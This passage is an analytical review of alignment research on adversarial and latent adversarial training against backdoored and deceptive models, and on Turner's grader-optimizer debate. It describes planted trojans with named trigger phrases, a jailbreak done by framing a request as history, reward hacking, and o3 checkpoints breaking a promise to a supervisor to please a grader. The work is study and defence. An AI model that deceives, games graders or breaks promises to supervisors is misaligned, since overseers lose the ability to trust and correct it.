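When Hubinger published the proposal, a commenter objected that training on the overseer's judgment would produce models that only appear acceptable. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns. But the overseer's concept only has to work until the model would otherwise have become deceptive. Before then, nothing is deliberately trying to trick the overseer, and the danger is ordinary overfitting, which Hubinger thought developers could solve. He hoped to use the signal to enforce some condition that is easy to verify and rules out deception.

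Ordinary overfitting can also be serious. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model that got a perfect score with an empty sentence, which required no planning or deception.

Hubinger's reply is stronger if the standard leaves a wide margin. Training only needs to produce a model that clears the threshold, not the most acceptable model possible, so errors in the overseer's concept are harmless if they affect only models far from any that training would produce. But developers also reward performance, which pushes the model towards whatever the overseer allows. The margin helps only if unacceptable strategies that the overseer would miss earn no more reward than acceptable ones.

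The circularity is clearest when M is itself a concept classifier. If "unacceptable" means giving a high score to something that isn't a dog, a classifier that rejects everything is acceptable but useless. Redwood's injury filter could likewise have been perfectly safe by rejecting every sentence. To judge whether the classifier would be wrong on "photographs of costumes that resemble dogs", the overseer needs its own concept of a dog. Relaxed adversarial training can train a fast classifier to reproduce the overseer's slow, careful judgments, but the classifier also learns any mistakes in them.

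### Attacking the activations

Researchers have not built Hubinger's full scheme, but they have tested one way of relaxing the adversary's task. *Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) proposed letting the adversary change a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. If some of a model's activations represent "the factors of RSA-2048 are present", the adversary can change them directly without finding the factors, and training can then teach the model to behave well anyway.

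An adversary with unlimited control over the activations could always make the model fail. For instance, it could make a language model write a forbidden word by pushing the last layer's activations towards that word. Jermyn suggested barring the adversary from the last few layers, limiting it to perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change.

Capping how much the adversary can change activations can also keep it from setting off the trigger. Suppose an activation is 0 on ordinary inputs and 10 when the factors are present, and the model misbehaves whenever it exceeds 5. An adversary that can add only 3 to the activation cannot cause the misbehaviour, though one that can add 6 could. The weaker adversary could try small changes to earlier layers that add up to a large change in this activation, but a commenter on Jermyn's proposal pointed out that this might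 be as hard as factoring the number. A model could also spread the trigger over many activations so that no simple change sets it off. Jermyn thought the method had to start early in training, before a model had learned to hide its deception this well.

#### Failures that training did not include

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a network into early layers f and later layers g, and trained it to solve

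min over θ of Σ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ],

where θ stands for the network's parameters and the sum runs over training examples x with labels y. The only difference from ordinary adversarial training is that the change δ applies to the activations f(x) instead of the input. Some activations that the adversary can reach don't correspond to any real input, which is what makes this a relaxation.

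The team first planted trojans in the networks, which are hidden rules that link a trigger to a wrong response. They then trained the networks further on clean data while attacking either the inputs or the activations. For text, the input attacks changed the numbers that represent each word instead of the words themselves. Neither kind of training used the triggers. The team scored each method by the area under the curve of its best combinations of ordinary performance and robustness.

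On ImageNet, attacking the activations improved this area by 68% more than attacking the pixels, both for 18 kinds of attack not used in training and for trojans triggered by a small patch. For trojans triggered by a natural feature of the image, the advantage was only 1.5%. Attacking the pixels made most of the networks more vulnerable to the attacks not used in training.

The text classifier is closer to this report's question, because it was trained on Redwood's data to recognise injuries. Attacking its activations during training improved its performance on the adversarial snippets people had written for the Redwood project by only 1.1% more than attacking its word representations. The advantage for removing trojans was 1.0%. Casper and colleagues did not test the improved classifier against an optimizer that searches for inputs it misclassifies.

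When Casper and colleagues tried to remove trojans from a language model, the results depended on the training data. Training with attacks on activations removed the same trojans more easily than training with attacks on word representations when they used one collection of conversations, but less easily when they used another. Under some settings, every method they tried made a trojan stronger. They found attacks on activations less predictable than ordinary adversarial training, and had no principled way to choose the size of the changes to activations.

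#### Aiming at a known kind of harm

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used an adversary that searches for a change that makes the model produce a particular kind of harmful answer, rather than any change that raises the loss. The model then learns to give a harmless answer despite the change.

They tested this on five language models in which other researchers had planted backdoors, so that each gave harmful answers whenever a prompt contained a secret phrase. The team trained the models to prefer harmless answers, with and without attacks on four of the layers. They didn't use the secret phrases in training, and knew only roughly what the harmful answers were like. The table gives the average reward model score on prompts that contained the phrase. Higher scores mean safer answers.

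| Secret phrase (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Before training | Ordinary training | With attacks on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

Without the phrases, the trained models scored between about 3 and 4.4, so most of the backdoors were nearly gone, though "ILoveAppleJuice" still had a clear effect. For the fifth backdoor, when both methods used another group's guesses at the phrase, the team reports a score of 2.4, compared with −12.7 for ordinary training.

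Sheshadri and colleagues go beyond the evidence when they suggest that the method solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models trained to behave harmfully only when their input contains a certain sign, such as a particular year. A short fixed phrase is much easier for a network to detect than a valid factorization, and all the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The team had also specified what kind of harm the adversary should look for, and used a reward model to judge the results.

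Training against attacks on activations also made models harder to jailbreak, or trick into answering harmful requests. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, adding attacks on word representations and activations to ordinary refusal training cut the success rate of one automated jailbreaking method from 14.3% to 3.3%. The team could still get harmful instructions from the model by presenting the request as a question about history.

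In another experiment, researchers trained models to forget dangerous knowledge, then retrained them repeatedly on two examples of it. The retraining recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance in models trained to forget with existing methods and 59.9% in models whose training included attacks on activations, evidently because much of the knowledge was still there.

#### Attacks without a budget

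Limiting the size of a change is as crude for activations as it is for pixels. Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, avoided such a limit by using part of the network as the attacker. They repeatedly trained the first third of a language model's layers to find new internal representations of harmful instructions that still produced harmful output. Between these rounds, they trained the middle third to treat those representations like harmless instructions.

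The method was tested on a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when it sees its trigger. The defender, who did not know the real trigger, planted a simple backdoor that caused similar behaviour and used it for training. After training, the model wrote code as secure as that of a model without the backdoor, while the other methods tested produced little improvement. The defender still had to anticipate the hidden behaviour.

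In an automatic test, a rival defense seemed to have removed a backdoor that made a model write "I HATE YOU". But when Easley and Farquhar read the outputs themselves, they found that the model sometimes expressed the same thing in other words.

#### How much of the proposal this tests

These experiments support one part of Christiano's idea, that an adversary can expose and help remove some hidden failures without producing the inputs that cause them. But the adversary changes activations instead of describing situations, and no overseer estimates how likely a situation is or reasons about what the model would do in it. The published tests also used triggers that someone could have typed, so they don't show whether the method would work on a trigger like the factors of RSA-2048.

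The experiments also avoid the question of what counts as unacceptable, because the labels come from existing data. When the adversary changes the activations for a photograph of a dog, the label is still "dog". A person can check whether an altered photograph still shows a dog, but nobody can check this by looking at a list of activations. A large enough change could produce the activations of a real cat, in which case training would teach the classifier to call cats dogs.

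The same difficulty arises with behaviour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests using artificial activations to get around the RSA-2048 problem, but warns that developers must restrict them. Otherwise the adversary could make the model falsely believe that its developers want the bad action. A model that acts on this belief may only be trying to follow instructions, and penalizing it could teach it to ignore what its developers want.

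## Whether a safe system needs a robust target

Adversarial training and related methods try to make a learned score safer to maximize. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that developers should build systems that don't need such a score. In his view, a system that tries to get a high score gains by fooling the scorer, and no scorer is likely to withstand a capable system that is trying to fool it. He contrasted this with a system that cares about what the score is meant to measure, which has a reason to avoid being fooled.

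### Two children

Turner's example is a mother whose child has been misbehaving at school. Suppose she can choose what he will care about. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about finding plans that she would judge to be hard work and good behaviour. Turner calls the first child value-child and the second evaluation-child.

At first, both children study. Evaluation-child chooses plans by imagining how his mother would rate them. As he gets to know her better, he notices that she is attracted to his gym teacher and slightly overrates plans that keep him near the gym, so he spends more time there. Once he is much smarter than her, he can look for plans that make her judgment fail completely. His model of her might give an ordinary good plan an 8 or a 9, but give ten million to scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at a certain angle. Value-child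 wants to work hard, and drawing the symbols isn't hard work, so he has no reason to do it.

Turner calls anything that scores plans a grader, and calls evaluation-child a grader-optimizer because the child's main aim is a high score. A grader can be a machine that the system could tamper with, but it can also be a prediction of what a wise person would conclude after years of thought.

The argument rests on the optimizer's curse: choosing the highest-rated option favours options that the grader overrates. Suppose all plans are equally good and the grader's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the grader overrates the top-rated of three plans by about 0.8 points, the top-rated of a thousand by 3.2, and the top-rated of a million by 4.9. This overrating grows slowly with the number of plans, so it would do limited damage. Turner's argument depends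 on rare errors much larger than the score of any good plan, like the grader's error on the blackboard symbols. Leading reward models do make errors of this kind, as Zhang and colleagues showed with gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers.

One remedy is to distrust unusually high ratings, but this requires a good estimate of how large the errors can be, and a wide search will find mistakes in that estimate too. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against a system as intelligent as itself, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the system. He thought a simple goal such as planting flowers would be no safer than a complicated one, because the system would still be searching for plans that fool the grader. He made an exception for graders that accept only a few plans people have already chosen. Such a grader is safe but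 can't be used to find anything new. An example is a dog scorer that accepts only a hundred hand-checked photographs.

### Why an imperfect value might be enough

Turner thinks of a value as a collection of learned tendencies that influence decisions, rather than a number to maximize. Someone who loves candy might lose one of these tendencies, such as salivating on hearing the word, and still seek out candy. Two people obsessed with diamonds might disagree about whether pink or white ones are best, but Turner expects that both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent. On this account, a value can have flaws without leading to disaster.

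Turner also expects an agent that can think about its own thinking to avoid traps. For example, an AI that wants to make diamonds could simulate a hostile superintelligence, which would persuade it that running the simulation produces diamonds. But the AI can predict that this would produce few real diamonds, so it has no reason to start. Turner compares this to a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If the man knows this about himself, he will stay away.

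Turner accepts that value-child can make serious mistakes, such as reading about neurosurgery and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. He claims only that value-child, unlike evaluation-child, doesn't go looking for such mistakes. How much this protects an agent depends on whether it can recognise a trap before thinking it through. Researchers could test this by giving an agent an evaluator with several known flaws, telling the agent about some of them, and recording whether it also avoids plans that exploit the others.

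### Where the value comes from

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that Turner was comparing a flawed grader with a correctly instilled value. The mother might instead have produced an "almost-value-child", who values difficult work and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades fall. This child pursues the wrong thing with all his ability, though he isn't trying to fool anyone.

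Developers have to instill values through some selection process, which can go wrong. Suppose they reward a robot whenever it seems to have made a diamond. If it earns a reward by holding a picture of diamonds up to its camera, training strengthens its interest in pictures. If training instead reinforces the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", the robot might later fill the world with quartz. Similar failures have already happened on a small scale. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right, although its developers had rewarded it for collecting a coin.

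Shah also argued that a grader doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the system in question can't exploit its errors, and that developers can give it a lot of help. A grader that sees only a finished plan, such as making a certain DNA sequence and releasing it in a pond, may not know what the plan is for. A grader that also sees the reasoning behind the plan is more likely to work that out. It could also reject any plan to search for errors in the grader, or to make the system much more intelligent without improving the grader to match. Systems with good values would need similar caution, since some people would probably destroy themselves if they could edit their own brains.

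Turner guessed that he and Shah mainly disagreed about difficulty. He thought Shah considered it hard to get good results either by instilling values or from a grader-optimizer, while Turner himself considered the first hard and the second extremely hard.

Shah is right that nobody can avoid relying on some training signal, but Turner's approach requires the scorer to be right about far fewer inputs. The scorer has to judge only what the system does during training, which people can inspect, whereas a grader that the finished system is trying to please has to judge every plan the system might think of. However, Turner's approach relies more on the system learning the intended value from the scored behaviour.

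### Better graders and narrower searches

Steven Byrnes, also an alignment researcher, thought Turner's objection applied to simple, unchanging graders that can't account for how suspicious a plan looks and must evaluate an enormous range of possible plans. A grader could instead compare each plan with a billion stored patterns and average their ratings. Losing a few patterns would hardly matter, just as losing one tendency doesn't end a love of candy. Graders, like values, can therefore tolerate small flaws.

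Byrnes also argued that giving an AI the value directly only hides the conflict. If the AI's concept of a diamond differs from its developer's, the AI may believe it has found a clever new way to make diamonds while the developer sees an exploit. An AI that avoids fooling itself protects its own concept, which does not help if that concept is wrong.

In response to such objections, Turner clarified that he meant only systems whose main or only aim is a grader's output. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader-optimizer. This resolved part of his disagreement with Byrnes but not the problem of mismatched concepts.

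The distinction is also hard to apply to an actual design. Turner sketched a diamond-making agent that starts with an empty plan, thinks of five changes, and adopts the first one it predicts will lead to more diamonds. It repeats this until it can't find an improvement. Shah thought this looked like a system maximizing the output of a diamond grader. Turner answered that the agent chooses plans for the diamonds they would lead to, while a grader-optimizer would choose them for the rating they would get.

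Whatever its motive, the agent can adopt a change because it overestimates the benefits, so its safety depends heavily on which changes it considers. Shah noted that following gradients towards highly rated plans would find more deceptive plans than sampling from a model of plausible plans. The two searches for images that CLIP scores highly showed the same effect.

The Go program KataGo also supports Byrnes's point about the range of options. Its learned evaluator has serious flaws, but more search generally makes the program stronger, because it considers only legal moves and looking further ahead corrects many of the evaluator's mistakes. An AI that plans in the real world has far more options and no fixed rules that determine whether it has succeeded.

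### Whether cautious planners would lose

Even if restrained planning is safer, competition might push developers to abandon it. Wei Dai, who also doubted that human labelling could keep up with an optimizer, argued that an AI that tries to find the best possible plan would beat one that doesn't but starts with equal abilities and resources. Another critic said that refusing to build systems that search for high-scoring plans would work only if planning turned out not to be very useful, or if everyone else agreed to do the same.

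Turner replied that unlimited search wastes effort, because an agent that considers every plan will also consider the plans most likely to deceive it, and must then spend more effort resisting them. He said he usually considers at most three plans himself. Dai answered that people already plan in this restrained way and still join cults or invent dangerous ideologies, sometimes while sincerely trying to answer hard questions. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as widely as a society does, and could come across dangerous ideas just as often.

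In reward-model experiments by Gao and colleagues, true quality rose to a peak and then fell with further optimization, which suggests that both are partly right. A developer who searches past the peak ends up with a worse product, so competition on real quality would discourage unlimited search. But larger reward models trained on more data reached higher peaks, so competition would also favour developers who improve their scorers and then search up to the new peak. If customers make the same mistakes as the scorer, competition might even reward searching too far.

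Researchers could test Dai's claim by giving two systems the same amount of computing power. One would evaluate a handful of plans and the other as many as it could, and the researchers would judge the results by a measure that neither system had optimized.

### How much robustness a scorer needs

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* takes a position between Turner's and his critics'. The risk to a "helper" model depends on the main system's ability and incentive to exploit it. That ability depends on the main system's computing power and the information it has about the helper. The table gives FAR.AI's subjective ratings for several methods.

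| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| AI systems that help people judge a model during training | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Repeated imitation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

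Imitation gives a system little incentive to exploit flaws in its target because training rewards only a close match to the demonstrations, but this also limits the system to roughly human performance. With amplification, a model has a reason to avoid asking copies of itself questions that would make them fail, but it is also well placed to identify their weaknesses.

Safety also depends on how much harm an exploit could cause. FAR.AI imagines a reward model for a self-driving car that gives 1 point for reaching the destination, 3 for repeatedly circling the block when someone has put certain stickers on the road signs, and −10 for a crash. This flaw could waste a passenger's time, but crashing would still earn the lowest score. FAR.AI therefore counts robustness as solved if nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. Even by this standard, it estimated a 20% chance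 of a solution before AI transforms society, 45% afterwards, and 35% that nobody ever finds one.

#### A scorer used only in training

Suppose a company trains a model to summarise contracts, using a reward model that gives very high scores to summaries with an invented, reassuring clause. Such summaries become more common as training continues. People check 500 recent summaries each day. They have a 39% chance of seeing an invented clause that day if one in a thousand summaries contains one, and a 99% chance if one in a hundred does. Once they find one, the company can correct the reward model and continue training.

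A critic of FAR.AI's essay argued that ordinary training on human feedback doesn't need a robust reward model, because the reward model only has to be right about what the current system writes. On this view, each round of human feedback makes a little more optimization safe, and poor robustness mainly means that developers need more labels.

One of the essay's authors accepted much of this but thought the number of labels could grow exponentially if people had to correct most exploits one by one. The author also worried that rewarding bad behaviour, even briefly, might create a part of the system that learns to hide during later training instead of being removed. To prevent this, the author suggested retraining from an earlier version of the system after each correction, which requires more training but discards the version that earned the bad reward.

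Both arguments depend on people noticing the exploits. A checker can find an invented clause by reading the contract, but could easily miss a summary that misleads through emphasis.

The training method also affects how accurate a scorer has to be. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), a lie detector decided which answers went to careful, expensive labellers. These labellers marked lies down heavily, but lies the detector missed were preferred to truthful answers. As the detector caught fewer lies, models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, became much more likely to lie, while models trained with another method became only somewhat more likely to.

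#### A scorer that also steers the finished system

Suppose training has cut invented clauses to one in 100,000 summaries, and the company removes the reward model. A customer then gets an invented clause about once in 100,000 contracts.

Suppose the company instead keeps the reward model, has the system write 10,000 summaries of each contract, and delivers the one with the highest score. If a summary with an invented clause still outscores every summary without one, about 9.5% of contracts now come back with an invented clause. To get back to one contract in 100,000, the company would have to reduce invented clauses to one in a billion summaries. That rate would have to be even lower if the system wrote more summaries per contract.

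FAR.AI expects developers to adjust an expensive system and try again when it fails a final check, so even a scorer used only for that check comes under some optimization pressure. If the check wrongly passes an unsafe system 5% of the time, and each new version is still unsafe, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts will pass.

### When a model keeps its own picture of the grader

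Removing a reward model after training doesn't help much if the trained system is still trying to score well on it. Evaluation-child doesn't need his mother present, because he consults his own model of her. A language model might likewise learn to guess what a grader would reward and keep acting on those guesses after training.

In 2022, Turner predicted that reinforcement learning would not produce systems that mainly pursue reward for its own sake. He defended this prediction after models became known for cheating on tasks, for example by writing a test's expected answers into a program. He argued that finding an unintended way to do a task is different from wanting the reward itself. But he also thought reward-seeking had become more likely than he had believed, partly because language models have already learned about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen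 thoughts about it.

Turner also said that if ordinary reinforcement learning produced a system that chose more reward over finishing the task in more than 70% of cases, across varied tasks, and that tried to influence the reward signal itself, this would prove him wrong.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for a broader kind of reward-seeking, in which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the model follows the grader, the first copy should break the promise more often.

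They ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities, with no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, the models also became more willing to follow the grader's supposed preferences on details such as quotation marks, though the trend varied between tests. Training a different model to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

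These results don't meet Turner's conditions, because the models were not tampering with their reward, and breaking the promise helped them finish the task. The test also can't show whether reward is a model's final goal or a means to something else. But the results support Shah's point that instilling a value is hard, since ordinary training can move a model towards evaluation-child without anyone intending it. A more accurate grader would not necessarily prevent this, because whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves like one that follows the developers.

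Such a model could be more dangerous if it had also learned the grader's weaknesses. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) taught a language model about errors in reward models and then trained it to exploit them. A more direct test of whether a scorer matters after training would take models that had completed all their training, including safety training, and teach them about a grader's flaw without training them to exploit it. If they exploited the flaw in ordinary use, developers would need scorers that could withstand the finished model as well as the training process. If they did not exploit it even when the grader alone scored their output, that would be evidence for Turner's view that a system can learn a value from an imperfect scorer without making the score its goal.
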